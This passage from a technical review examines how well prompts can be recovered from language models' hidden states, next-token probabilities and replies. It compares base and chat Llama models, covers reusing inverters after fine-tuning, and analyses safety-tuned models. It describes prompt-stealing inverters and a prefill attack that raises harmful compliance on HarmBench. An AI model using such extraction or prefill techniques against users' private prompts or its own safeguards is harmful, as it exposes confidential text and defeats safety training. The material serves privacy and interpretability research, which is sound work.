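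Preference training could cause some information to be lost to rounding, though this probably matters little in practice. Suppose that training raises the logit of "Sure" by 8 after almost every request and leaves the other logits alone. If "Sure" was already the top prediction, the log-probabilities of all the other tokens fall by about 8. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart and numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, so a log-probability that falls from −10 to −18 is stored half as precisely. When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit inputs for the smallest GPT-2, BLEU rose only from 38.5 to 39.7, within the margin of error, but they didn't run this test on Llama 2 Chat.

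Morris and colleagues also devised a test that needs no inverter. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared Llama 2's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell towards zero further along in the passage, because it mostly reflects the most likely tokens. But many bits of the stored probabilities still differed, even around 100 tokens after the changed word. They ran this test only on the base model. Running it on Llama 2 Chat as well would test their claim more directly than a BLEU score, though a changed bit shows only that two prompts produce different probabilities, not that an inverter can recover the prompts from them.

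Instruction tuning seems less likely to remove information about the text from the hidden states themselves, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in Phi-4-mini-instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

### What the model writes next

Nazir and colleagues obtained their best results by giving the inverter probabilities from several generation steps. The target model writes a reply, always choosing its likeliest token, and the inverter receives one compressed vector per token. The inverters for the 16-step and 32-step rows below both trained on 16 steps. The scores are BLEU:

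| Test prompts | Steps at test | Base | Chat | Base minus chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1 | 59.3 | 55.3 | 4.0 |
| General instructions | 16 | 74.9 | 71.8 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 32 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 3.4 |
| Coding requests | 1 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 5.9 |
| Coding requests | 16 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 1.8 |
| Coding requests | 32 | 71.2 | 83.0 | −11.8 |
| Anthropic prompts | 1 | 22.8 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
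| Anthropic prompts | 16 | 49.8 | 29.1 | 20.7 |
| Anthropic prompts | 32 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 21.8 |

On general instructions, the gap barely changes with the number of steps, but it more than doubles on the Anthropic prompts and reverses on coding requests. These changes can't come from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because that state is the same however long the reply is.

Nazir and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra steps to echoing. A base model often repeats its prompt word for word. After "Write a short letter to Maria Keller about the unpaid rent", it might write the same sentence again, since it has seen many web pages that repeat their headings. When it reaches the surname, "Keller" is the most likely next token, and the inverter can read it directly from the probabilities at that step. A chat model is more likely to paraphrase, perhaps with "Here is a letter to your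 tenant". That reveals the topic but not the original wording, and the name may never appear.

The reply can also help the inverter recover a prompt without repeating its words. In an example from *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 Chat answered the prompt "Tell me about a time you felt afraid" by saying that as an AI it had no emotions, "including fear", and the inverter recovered the prompt exactly. Nazir and colleagues tracked the inverter's probability for each word of this prompt as the reply got longer. "Afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear", as expected, and "felt" became recoverable when it wrote "have", though the connection between those two words is less obvious.

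Echoing may also explain why the chat model was easier to invert on coding requests. Asked to "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array", Llama 2 Chat began its reply by introducing a simple Python script and restating the task almost word for word. This opening sentence is 19 tokens long, if words and punctuation marks are counted as tokens. An inverter with 16 steps misses the word "array", while one with 32 steps gets the whole sentence. If many replies begin this way, that would account for much of the chat model's rise from 65.1 to 83.0 with the extra steps. The base model gained only 4.3 points.

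The exact-match results also fit the explanation that base models copy and chat models paraphrase. With 16 steps on coding requests, the two models had similar BLEU scores, but the inverter recovered 34.6 percent of prompts perfectly from the base model and 23.4 percent from the chat model. A paraphrase usually preserves most of the words but not all of them, which would reduce exact matches more than BLEU.

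Nazir and colleagues conclude that chat models are "inherently harder to invert" because their training discourages verbatim repetition, but their own result on coding requests is an exception. Repetition also can't fully explain the one-step gaps, since the model hasn't written anything yet at that point, though a model about to copy its prompt may already give a higher probability to the prompt's first word.

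The base and chat models differ much more when they are asked to repeat their prompts. With the best of the requests that Morris and colleagues tried, Llama 2 repeated 36.5 percent of the general instructions exactly and 64.5 percent of the Anthropic prompts. Both rates were higher than their inverter's for the same model. Llama 2 Chat repeated none of the prompts, but it was the only one of the two models that had been told not to reveal its instructions. The difference is therefore some evidence about obedience but very little about hidden states.

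### Inverters that see only the reply

One way to find out how much of a gap comes from the reply is to withhold the probabilities from the inverter. Zhang and colleagues gave a T5 inverter only the text of 64 sampled replies to each prompt. It scored 67.7 BLEU and 41.0 percent exact match for Llama 2, and 56.8 BLEU and 21.1 percent exact match for Llama 2 Chat. Scores were lower for the chat model even though its replies could be up to 64 tokens long, twice the base model's limit of 32.

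This gap of 10.9 BLEU points is larger than any one-step gap on general instructions, and the inverter used no hidden states or probabilities. A multi-step comparison like Nazir and colleagues' could therefore show a large gap even if both models encoded the prompt equally well.

But text-only inverters don't always work better on the base model. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write text backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it. Given a reply, it continues backwards into the prompt. They compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 100 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. BLEU was 40.6 for the base model and 63.1 for the chat model. They conclude that instruction tuning appears to make inversion easier.

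It is hard to tell whether the chat model's replies reveal more or its inverter was better trained. Suhail and colleagues trained each inverter from scratch on text that its own target model had generated. Qwen's chat version probably generates more text resembling questions and answers, which would prepare its inverter better for the test. Suhail and colleagues then fine-tuned the inverter on only 400 real prompts, so this advantage could matter a lot. Both exact match scores (35.1 and 64.8 percent) are higher than the corresponding token F1 scores, which is impossible under the usual definitions because every perfect reconstruction has a token F1 of 100. The exact match scores may count matching tokens instead of whole prompts.

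A researcher could compare the later hidden states of a base model and a chat model fairly by giving both the same fixed continuation instead of using their own replies, so that the states reflect the same tokens. A text-only inverter trained on the models' own replies would separately measure how much of the input can be recovered from what each model writes.

### Where the chat template puts the last token

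With Llama 3's chat template, a header identifying the speaker comes before the user's words. After them come a marker that ends the user's turn and a second header that announces the assistant's reply. This changes the last-token state even if the model's weights stay the same. For the letter to Maria Keller, the differences are:

| | Without a template | With a template |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | "rent" | The line breaks that end the assistant's header |
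| Same token for every prompt? | No | Yes |
| Likely next token | A full stop | The first word of the reply |
| How "rent" reaches the last-token state | Directly, since the state starts as its embedding | Only through attention |

Without a template, an inverter may recover the last word of the prompt very easily. Most of the training prompts in Morris and colleagues' collection come from a source that averages about 21 words per prompt, so one word accounts for roughly 5 points of token F1. Nazir and colleagues found a one-step gap of 4.2 points of token F1 on general instructions, which a template could in principle produce by itself. The template's real effect is probably smaller, because many prompts end in a question mark or a full stop, which an inverter can often guess.

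A template could also make recovery easier. At "rent", a base model only has to continue a sentence, often with just a full stop. At the end of the assistant's header, the model has to begin a suitable reply, which requires information about what the user wants. Because the final token never varies, differences between the last-token states come entirely from the rest of the input, which may simplify the inverter's task. The fixed ending doesn't by itself give different prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues found clear distances between the states for 10,000 passages that all ended in the same words.

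Neither Morris et al. nor Nazir et al. say whether they used Llama 2 Chat's template when they collected the probabilities for their inverters. If they did, the template and the chat training both contribute to the gap between the base and chat models. Otherwise, their results are for a chat model given text in a format it wasn't trained on.

The template matters less to an observer who has the hidden states at all positions. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so markers placed after "rent" can't change the state at "rent". A researcher can give both models the same tokens up to that point and compare their states there. Giving the base model the full template would also equalise the input, but the base model may have had little or no training on the markers, so they could affect it in unusual ways.

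### Llama 3 Instruct

Nazir and colleagues also inverted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with lower scores than for either Llama 2 model. These are the BLEU scores with 16 steps:

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 74.9 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| Coding requests | 66.9 | 65.1 | 51.8 |
| Anthropic prompts | 49.8 | 29.1 | 22.0 |

They suggest that Llama 3 is harder to invert because its training in safety and instruction-following is more robust. That's possible, but they didn't test the Llama 3.1 base model, and the explanation depends on how that model would have scored. If it had scored 74.9 on general instructions, as the Llama 2 base model did, further training would have lowered its score by 11.2 points, far more than the 3.1 points for Llama 2. If it had scored 66.8, the drop would have been the same as Llama 2's, and the rest of the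 difference would have other causes.

Several other factors could explain the difference in scores. Nazir and colleagues trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 epochs and the others for 100, and they don't show whether the scores had levelled off by the end of training. The two generations of Llama also differ in their pretraining.

Llama 3's larger vocabulary could have affected the compression step. Nazir and colleagues describe the hidden state by the probabilities of about 4,200 randomly chosen tokens, which is 13 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary but only 3 percent of Llama 3's. If Llama 3's vocabulary has more rare tokens with nearly identical unembedding rows, its compressed vectors would be more sensitive to rounding errors. Nazir and colleagues could check this by choosing only common tokens.

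The smaller gain from extra steps for Llama 3.1 Instruct does fit their explanation. Going from 16 to 32 steps raised BLEU on the Anthropic prompts by 5.3 points for Llama 2 Chat but only 0.8 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. On coding requests, the gains were 17.9 and 8.7 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 Instruct's replies may reveal less of the prompt, and post-training could well have caused this. But a change in the replies would be little evidence of what the last-token state contains. An inverter with half as much training may also make worse use of the later steps.

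### No direct comparison at the middle layers

All the paired results above come from the top of the model or from its replies. No published experiment seems to have trained matching inverters on the middle-layer states of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The gaps at the top don't show how the middle layers would compare, because instruction tuning aims to change a model's predictions, which it makes from its final state, and the middle layers could keep the prompt in much the same form as before.

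Each study of middle layers covers a base model or its instruction-tuned version, but not both. The November 2025 version of *Rep2Text* by Zhao and colleagues includes Llama-3.1-8B but no such pair among its target models. The same group's later work on verbalization covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the texts and scores in the two studies differ too much for a meaningful comparison of the results. Li and colleagues also report no results for a base counterpart.

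Dong and colleagues' searches at least show that instruction-tuned models keep most of the prompt in their middle layers. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, and perfectly recovered a larger share of long coding prompts from it than from the general model. Additional training on code therefore didn't make coding prompts harder to recover, and may have made them easier to recover. But this comparison doesn't show how turning a base model into an assistant affects recovery.

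## Reusing an inverter after fine-tuning: how far the hidden states move

A researcher can apply an inverter trained for the original model to the fine-tuned model without retraining it. If the inverter still recovers the text, fine-tuning has moved the hidden states only a little in the directions the inverter uses. If it fails, the states have moved, but they may contain as much information about the text as before.

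### A rotation that defeats the old inverter

Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that there are only four prompts. The inverter stores the original model's state for each prompt and returns the prompt whose stored state is nearest to the one it receives. Fine-tuning then rotates every state by 90 degrees:

| Prompt about the | Original state | State after fine-tuning | Old inverter's answer |
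|---|---|---|---|
| rent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | bill |
| bill | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | loan |
| loan | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | deposit |
| deposit | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | rent |

After fine-tuning, the old inverter gets every prompt wrong. But the separation margin (the smallest distance between two states) is still 1.41, and an inverter retrained on the new states gets every prompt right.

A rotation of 30 degrees would not have affected the old inverter's score. The state for "rent" would move to (0.87, 0.50), which is 0.52 from its old position and 1 from the stored state for "bill". But noise of only 0.26 could then cause a mistake, compared with 0.71 before the rotation. A perfect score on the new model therefore doesn't mean that the states stayed where they were.

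The same reasoning applies to large inverters. Suppose an inverter starts by multiplying the hidden state h by a matrix M, and fine-tuning replaces h with Rh, where R is a rotation. A retrained inverter can use MR⁻¹ in place of M. Since MR⁻¹Rh = Mh, its later steps receive the same numbers as before, so it can reach the same score. This works for any invertible matrix R, although rounding errors matter more if R shrinks some directions a lot. A practical example is the compressed vectors of Nazir and colleagues, which are a linear transformation of the final hidden state.

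Wolfram and Schein (2025) point out in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* that two networks can have the same hidden states except for the order or signs of the numbers. Hidden states can also differ by a rotation, because Llama's normalisation step divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. A developer could merge that step's learned scaling factors into the neighbouring weights, rotate all the weight matrices to match, and get a model with different hidden states but the same outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to do this, because it starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only slightly.

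If an old inverter fails on a fine-tuned model's hidden states, a researcher can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and fit a linear map from the new states to the old ones. If the inverter works on the mapped states, fine-tuning has only changed how the states encode the text. If it still fails, the researcher has to train a new inverter to find out whether the text is recoverable.

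### Models derived from Llama 3

Dong and colleagues studied reuse as an attack. A company may fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights private. An attacker who sees the hidden states could then try to search for the text using the original model's weights instead.

The attacker first has to identify the original model. Dong and colleagues used t-SNE to plot hidden states from several models in two dimensions, and models with the same origin clustered together. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The plot therefore shows that derived models resemble their original more than other families, but not how far their hidden states have moved.

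To automate the identification, Dong and colleagues trained autoencoders, small networks that compress a hidden state and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on Llama 3's states should reconstruct similar states well and others badly. They tested 201 models derived from Llama 3 (75 fine-tuned, 70 merged and 56 adapters) and 13 that they considered independent. The reconstruction errors of most derived models differed clearly from those of the independent ones, and Dong and colleagues attribute the exceptions to wrong labels. With one autoencoder each for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they identified a model's origin almost perfectly.

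Unlike distances between states, an autoencoder's error depends on the axes, so a large rotation would probably have raised it. The result suggests that most derived models keep roughly the original coordinates. Still, separating derived models from independent ones is a fairly easy test. One independent model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has states of a different width, which would distinguish it without an autoencoder. Another model counted as independent was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, although Dong and colleagues treat Llama 3.1 as derived from Llama 3 in their next experiment.

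That experiment had two targets. One was Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical instructions. The other was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later release from Meta. Dong and colleagues took middle-layer states at all positions and ran Token Basis Selection, their search for deep layers, with the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tried training the stand-in to imitate the target's hidden states on about 9,500 general prompts before the search. With the same base vectors and learning rate throughout, the token F1 scores were as follows:

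| Source of the hidden states | Weights used in the search | Mental health prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct after imitation training | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct after imitation training | 30.8 | 16.7 |

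The true-weights scores in the first row are for the original model. Dong and colleagues' tables give no scores for the two derived models with their own weights, so the comparison assumes that those models would be about as easy to search.

The settings that worked best for the original model could work worst for a derived one. Using singular vectors as the base vectors, which fits the search more closely to Llama 3's own embeddings, raised token F1 on the mental health prompts from 90.6 to 93.3 for Llama 3 but lowered it from 32.1 to 14.8 for the medical model.

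Dong and colleagues conclude that post-training, as in Llama 3.1, protects prompts better than fine-tuning does. After imitation training, the medical model's scores were about 13 points higher than Llama 3.1's on both sets of prompts, or around five standard errors. Without imitation training, the gap on the mental health prompts was only 4.6 points, and under two other settings Llama 3.1 was the easier target. Llama 3.1 also supports more languages and much longer inputs than Llama 3, and developers often add such abilities through further pretraining, so post-training may not be the only difference between the two. Neither target shows how turning a base model into an assistant affects recovery, because the stand-in was already instruction-tuned.

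Any such protection works only against an attacker who has the wrong weights. Dong and colleagues trained a T5 inverter on Llama 3.1's own middle-layer states, and it recovered 61.4 percent of short general instructions exactly, with a token F1 of 96.9. The states still contained the text, even though the search with Llama 3's weights recovered little of it.

### Why a search fails where a trained inverter succeeds

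Dong and colleagues also reused a trained inverter, but in the opposite direction. They trained T5 on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it unchanged to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its best token F1 was 78.6 on the mental health prompts and 40.6 on the coding prompts, which they describe as close to the scores without reuse. Reuse may have lowered the scores somewhat, since in their tests of defences a T5 inverter trained for ten epochs scored 88.8 on Llama 3 with mental health prompts.

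For each prompt, the distance between the two models' states is the same in both directions. Yet on the mental health prompts the search scored 27.5 and the trained inverter scored 78.6. Some of the inverter's matches must be common words such as "I" and "my", which it could guess, but guessing is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. A low search score is therefore poor evidence that the states have moved far.

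The search is fragile because it has to reproduce the observed states with the wrong model. Let f be the stand-in's layers up to the middle, e* the true input embeddings, and h the observed states. Then h = f(e*) + δ, where δ is the difference from fine-tuning. The search looks for embeddings e such that f(e) = h. For small differences, J(e − e*) = δ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. If the layers shrink changes in some direction by a factor of 20, a shift of 0.1 in the states becomes an error of 2 in the embeddings, which may be enough to select a different token.

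A trained inverter can recover text without reversing the stand-in's layers. It has learned from thousands of examples which differences between hidden states correspond to differences in the text, and it can use learned patterns of language to correct small errors.

Dong and colleagues' tests with noise fit this explanation. When they added noise to the hidden states, Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level they tried, while the trained inverter still worked well at mild levels. Adding noise to the input embeddings instead reduced Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 0.65 to below 0.4, but hardly affected the inverter. A trained inverter is therefore better for checking whether readable text can still be recovered after fine-tuning, while a search such as Token Basis Selection is more sensitive to small shifts in the hidden states.

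### Moving inverters to other models

In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested whether inverters trained on Llama 2 7B would work on larger versions. This was possible because their inverters read next-token probabilities, and all sizes of Llama 2 share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An inverter for hidden states wouldn't have fitted the wider states of the larger models. The token F1 scores were as follows:

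| Test prompts | Version | 7B | 13B | 70B | Loss from 7B to 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Base | 77.7 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 22.8 |
| General instructions | Chat | 75.8 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 |
| Coding requests | Base | 76.3 | 48.4 | 52.1 | 27.9 |
| Coding requests | Chat | 76.6 | 37.3 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| Anthropic prompts | Base | 56.2 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic prompts | Chat | 55.6 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 23.1 |

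The chat inverter lost 9 to 11 points more than the base inverter on each set of prompts. If the scores are independent, these differences are 2.3 to 3.4 standard errors, so they are probably real.

Separate tuning could be the reason. If the base models' probabilities were fairly similar and Meta's chat training changed each size differently, the two chat models would be further apart than the two base models. But Morris and colleagues never took an inverter trained on a base model and tested it on that model's chat version, so we can't tell from their results how far chat training moved either model.

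The chat models could also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the prompt. For instance, if chat training raised the logit of "Sure" by 8 in the 7B model but only by 5 in the 13B, the old inverter would receive unfamiliar values for every prompt. Retraining would fix this. Subtracting each model's average log-probability for each token might help without retraining, and would be an easy way to test this explanation.

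The chat inverter may be a third cause. Its score of 75.8 on the 7B model matches that of the variant optimised for Llama 2 Chat, and the optimisation may have made it depend more on details of that model.

Nazir and colleagues suggest that strong inverters specialise in this way. In 2025, they moved their own chat inverter, which reads 16 generation steps, from Llama 2 7B Chat to the 13B model and to Mistral 7B Instruct. For comparison, they tested the text-only inverter of Zhang and colleagues on Mistral:

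| Inverter | Test prompts | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed probabilities | General instructions | 84.2 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| Compressed probabilities | Coding requests | 82.9 | 48.0 | 43.1 |
| Compressed probabilities | Anthropic prompts | 57.8 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Text only | General instructions | 79.5 | – | 61.0 |
| Text only | Coding requests | 80.3 | – | 69.9 |
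| Text only | Anthropic prompts | 42.7 | – | 35.9 |

On the 7B model it was trained on, the newer inverter scores well above the chat inverter of Morris and colleagues. On the 13B model, it scores only 3.8 points higher on general instructions and 8.7 points lower on the Anthropic prompts. Nazir and colleagues think that it learned to use features specific to the 7B model. A text-only inverter has less information and may have to learn more general patterns. The Mistral results fit this explanation, since the text-only inverter lost 7 to 19 points and the newer inverter lost 39 to 47.

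However, some of the larger loss may come from the conversion between models. Mistral's vocabulary shares 24,184 tokens with Llama 2's. For each prediction, Nazir and colleagues find the Llama 2 hidden state that best reproduces Mistral's log-probabilities for the shared tokens, then give the inverter the probabilities that state would produce. Even the best state may not fit exactly. The same is true of the 13B model, because the conversion has to approximate its 5,120-number states with 4,096 numbers.

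The two chat inverters also give different estimates of the gap between the same two models. On the Anthropic prompts, the older inverter loses 23.1 points when moved from the 7B model to the 13B model, and the newer one loses 34.0. On coding requests, the older one loses 39.3 points and the newer one 34.9. If changing the inverter can alter the loss by 11 points, an extra loss of 9 to 11 points for chat models is weak evidence that tuning made them diverge.

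### Measuring the shift without an inverter

Several recent papers measure the effect of fine-tuning with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. The researcher collects each model's hidden states in a matrix with one row per input and subtracts the average row. If A and B are the resulting matrices, then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.

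In the example with four prompts, the numerator and the denominator are both 8, so CKA is exactly 1, yet the old inverter got every prompt wrong. High CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that an old inverter will work. Fine-tuning may also lower CKA just by rearranging the information about the text in the hidden states, so low CKA doesn't show that this information has been lost.

Wolfram and Schein provide the most direct comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Their measure, which rotation doesn't affect either, is based on nearest neighbours. For each text in a collection, they found the ten other texts with the most similar last-token states in each model, then calculated the overlap between the two sets. For the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, the overlap was high at all depths on web text, but much lower in the later layers on prompts from IFEval,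 a test of instruction following. They suggest that the later layers may perform functions that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers.

High overlap in the early and middle layers is encouraging for reuse, but it doesn't guarantee that an inverter will work. Wolfram and Schein also found considerable overlap between separately trained models. For one web text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours out of 2,047 candidates, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. An inverter for one of these models still couldn't take the other's states as input, because they have a different width.

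Cosine similarity, which compares two states number by number, would detect a rotation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies it to robot-control models built on Llama 2. Four models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks had similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 of 32 and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31. Changing how the model outputs its actions had a larger effect, mostly in the last third of the layers. But these figures compare averages over many images, and averages can stay similar even when individual states change.

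Another test that depends on the axes uses sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. A researcher could train one on a base model, apply it to the chat version, and measure how much the reconstruction error rises and which features remain active on the same inputs. Dong and colleagues' identification test used ordinary autoencoders in a similar way, but it doesn't show whether individual features are preserved.

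In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The changes were again largest in the late layers, in about the last tenth. Attention patterns changed much more in Llama-3.2-1B (average Kullback–Leibler divergences of about 7 to 10) than in Llama-2-7B (about 0 to 1). Old inverters might therefore work better on larger models after fine-tuning, but these two models come from different generations, and a change in attention doesn't translate directly into a change in hidden states.

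It may be possible to predict, before fine-tuning, the layers at which an old inverter will fail. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA to find the layers where a model's representation changes abruptly from one layer to the next. Supervised fine-tuning also modified these layers the most.

The amount of change depends on the training, so a measurement on one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. In *SliceFine* (2025), CKA stayed high even in the final layer after fine-tuning on two tasks that involve recognising paraphrases. For sentiment and grammatical acceptability, CKA fell as the rank of the update increased, which let the weights change in more directions. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3-8B trained further on different data. Training on scientific papers from arXiv moved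 the final layer furthest from the base model on average.

For prompt recovery, it also matters which tokens the states belong to. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares versions of an instruction-tuned model, each fine-tuned to translate different languages. CKA between these versions was often above 0.95 for the source text, even at layer 36, but fell below 0.20 in some cases for the translation. If instruction tuning has a similar effect, the states at the user's words would change much less than those at the model's reply. A base model's inverter would then have the best chance of working on the user's words in the early and middle layers.

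## Hidden states of safety-tuned models

When an assistant model refuses a request, the hidden states at the words of the request may still identify it exactly. Suppose someone asks for a threatening letter to Maria Keller about unpaid rent, and the model replies "I can't help with that". The reply mentions neither Keller nor the rent, but the model computed the hidden states for the request before it wrote the reply. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the refusal can't change those states.

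Whether a model will repeat its input is a separate question from whether its hidden states contain that input. Safety tuning trains what the model will say, but it could also affect what the hidden states contain, because it changes the weights. However, a model that refuses only harmful requests has to keep enough information to distinguish a request to kill a neighbour from a request to kill a computer process.

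### What remains behind a refusal

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model complied with 12.4 percent of them. When the researchers wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it, it complied with 84.9 percent. Refusal training had not removed what the model needed to answer, though those first words may have restated part of the request.

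Zou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise harmful answers from the hidden states at each token of the reply. Stopping the reply when a classifier flagged a token cut the average success rate of direct requests and four kinds of attack from 32.6 to 6.8 percent. The hidden states of a refusal-trained model therefore contain enough information to detect a harmful answer, but recovering the wording of a request requires far more.

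In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) converted hidden states from the model's reply into lists of the 20 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens for each state. A judge then counted the tokens that named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request. While one version of Qwen1.5-4B was refusing two requests, these lists included "credentials" and "phishing".

The main experiment compared two copies of each Qwen1.5 model, at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy was only safety-tuned, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety tuning. Both copies refused nearly all HarmBench requests, but the copies trained on harmful examples had more harm-related tokens on average. The largest average gap, for the 4B model, was only 0.106 tokens out of 20. Some of that gap may come from differences in the replies, since each copy wrote its own refusals. The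 experiment also had no untuned model for comparison, so it can't show whether safety tuning reduced the number of harm-related tokens.

### Recovering harmful requests

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues tested recovery of the requests themselves. They used 250 harmful requests from five public collections, averaging 16 tokens, with 25 in each of ten categories such as fraud and malware. As in their test on clinical notes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the target and the inverter, Qwen3-32B answered questions from the reconstruction, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. The two questions were what the user wanted and which category of harm the request belonged to. They also tested three verbalizers for comparison.

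| Source of the answer | Intent | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No reconstruction (floor) | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Inverter before preference training | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Inverter after four rounds of preference training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| UAV | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| LatentQA | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Activation oracle | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Original request (ceiling) | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The final inverter scores 76 percent of the way from floor to ceiling for intent and 88 percent for category. The category floor is high because even an unrelated category scores 0.25 on the grading scale.

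These scores measure meaning rather than wording. One request asked for an anonymous letter telling a colleague that their biracial marriage was disgusting. Before preference training, the inverter produced a request for a letter to a man dating a woman of another race, with the same insult. This output received full marks for intent, although it omitted that the recipient was a married colleague and that the letter should be anonymous.

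The results show that a safety-tuned model's last-token state can reveal what a harmful request was about. They don't show whether safety tuning made recovery harder or easier, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test the untuned Llama 3.1 base model for comparison.

A fair test would also need harmless requests of the same length as the harmful ones. Suppose intent recovery fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.77 in the tuned one for harmful requests, and from 0.88 to 0.80 for harmless requests. The drop would be 0.08 in both cases, so it would not be specific to harmful content.

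The token position of the hidden state also matters. Zhao and colleagues took the state at the final token of the text, but safety tuning may have a stronger effect at the end of a chat template, where the model begins its reply.

### When the inverter refuses

An inverter made from a safety-tuned model may refuse to write out a harmful request or produce a milder one. A shortage of harmful requests in the training data can add to the problem. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained their inverter without the chat messages that a moderation system had flagged.

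Their test gives a score of 0 to refusals, empty answers and unrelated answers. Their main evaluation also sets the score to 0 when an answer contains a phrase such as "cannot tell". That rule catches answers that say information is missing, but would miss a refusal such as "I can't help with that". A low score could therefore mean either that the state lacked the information or that one of the models declined to report it.

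When Qwen3-32B saw the original requests, its answers about intent scored a ceiling of 0.99, so neither it nor the grader can have refused often. Any substantial number of refusals must have come from the inverter. If the inverter had refused 25 of the 250 requests, its average for the other 225 would be 0.86 instead of 0.77.

Softening is harder to detect. After preference training, the inverter's reconstruction of a request for a podcast script arguing that women are inferior to men led Qwen3-32B to describe it as a persuasive piece promoting a lifestyle. This could be softening or an ordinary error, since the earlier version of the inverter had turned the same request into a blog post about wanting to be a white supremacist, which is wrong but no milder. A researcher could compare how often harmful requests are reconstructed as harmless with how often harmless requests are reconstructed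 as harmful. Softening should make the first error much more common than the second.

Several checks can separate a refusal from missing information:

- **Score the true request.** The researcher computes the probability that the inverter gives to the true text, first with the right hidden state and then with the state of another harmful request. If the right state consistently gives a higher probability, the inverter is using information about the request, even if its most likely output is a refusal.
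- **Train a classifier on the states.** If it can identify the category of harm in new requests, the states contain at least that much.
- **Use an inverter without safety tuning,** such as T5 or a base model, and train it on the same examples.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used similar checks to find out why an activation oracle, the type of verbalizer described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), had failed. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, while strict copies refused to reveal it.

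An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 93 percent of tests when the cooperative copies were giving hints. It did worse on the strict copies, which were trained to refuse. The oracle read states from the reply, and a refusal contains fewer clues than a hint, so the worse result doesn't prove that refusal training removed the word from the strict copies' states.

Oracles did worse when they had trained on the states of the model they would read. For cooperative copies trained only on the word game, the original oracle named the secret word in 94 percent of tests across all kinds of prompt. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word did so in 71 percent of tests, and oracles trained on a copy with the same word in 35 percent.

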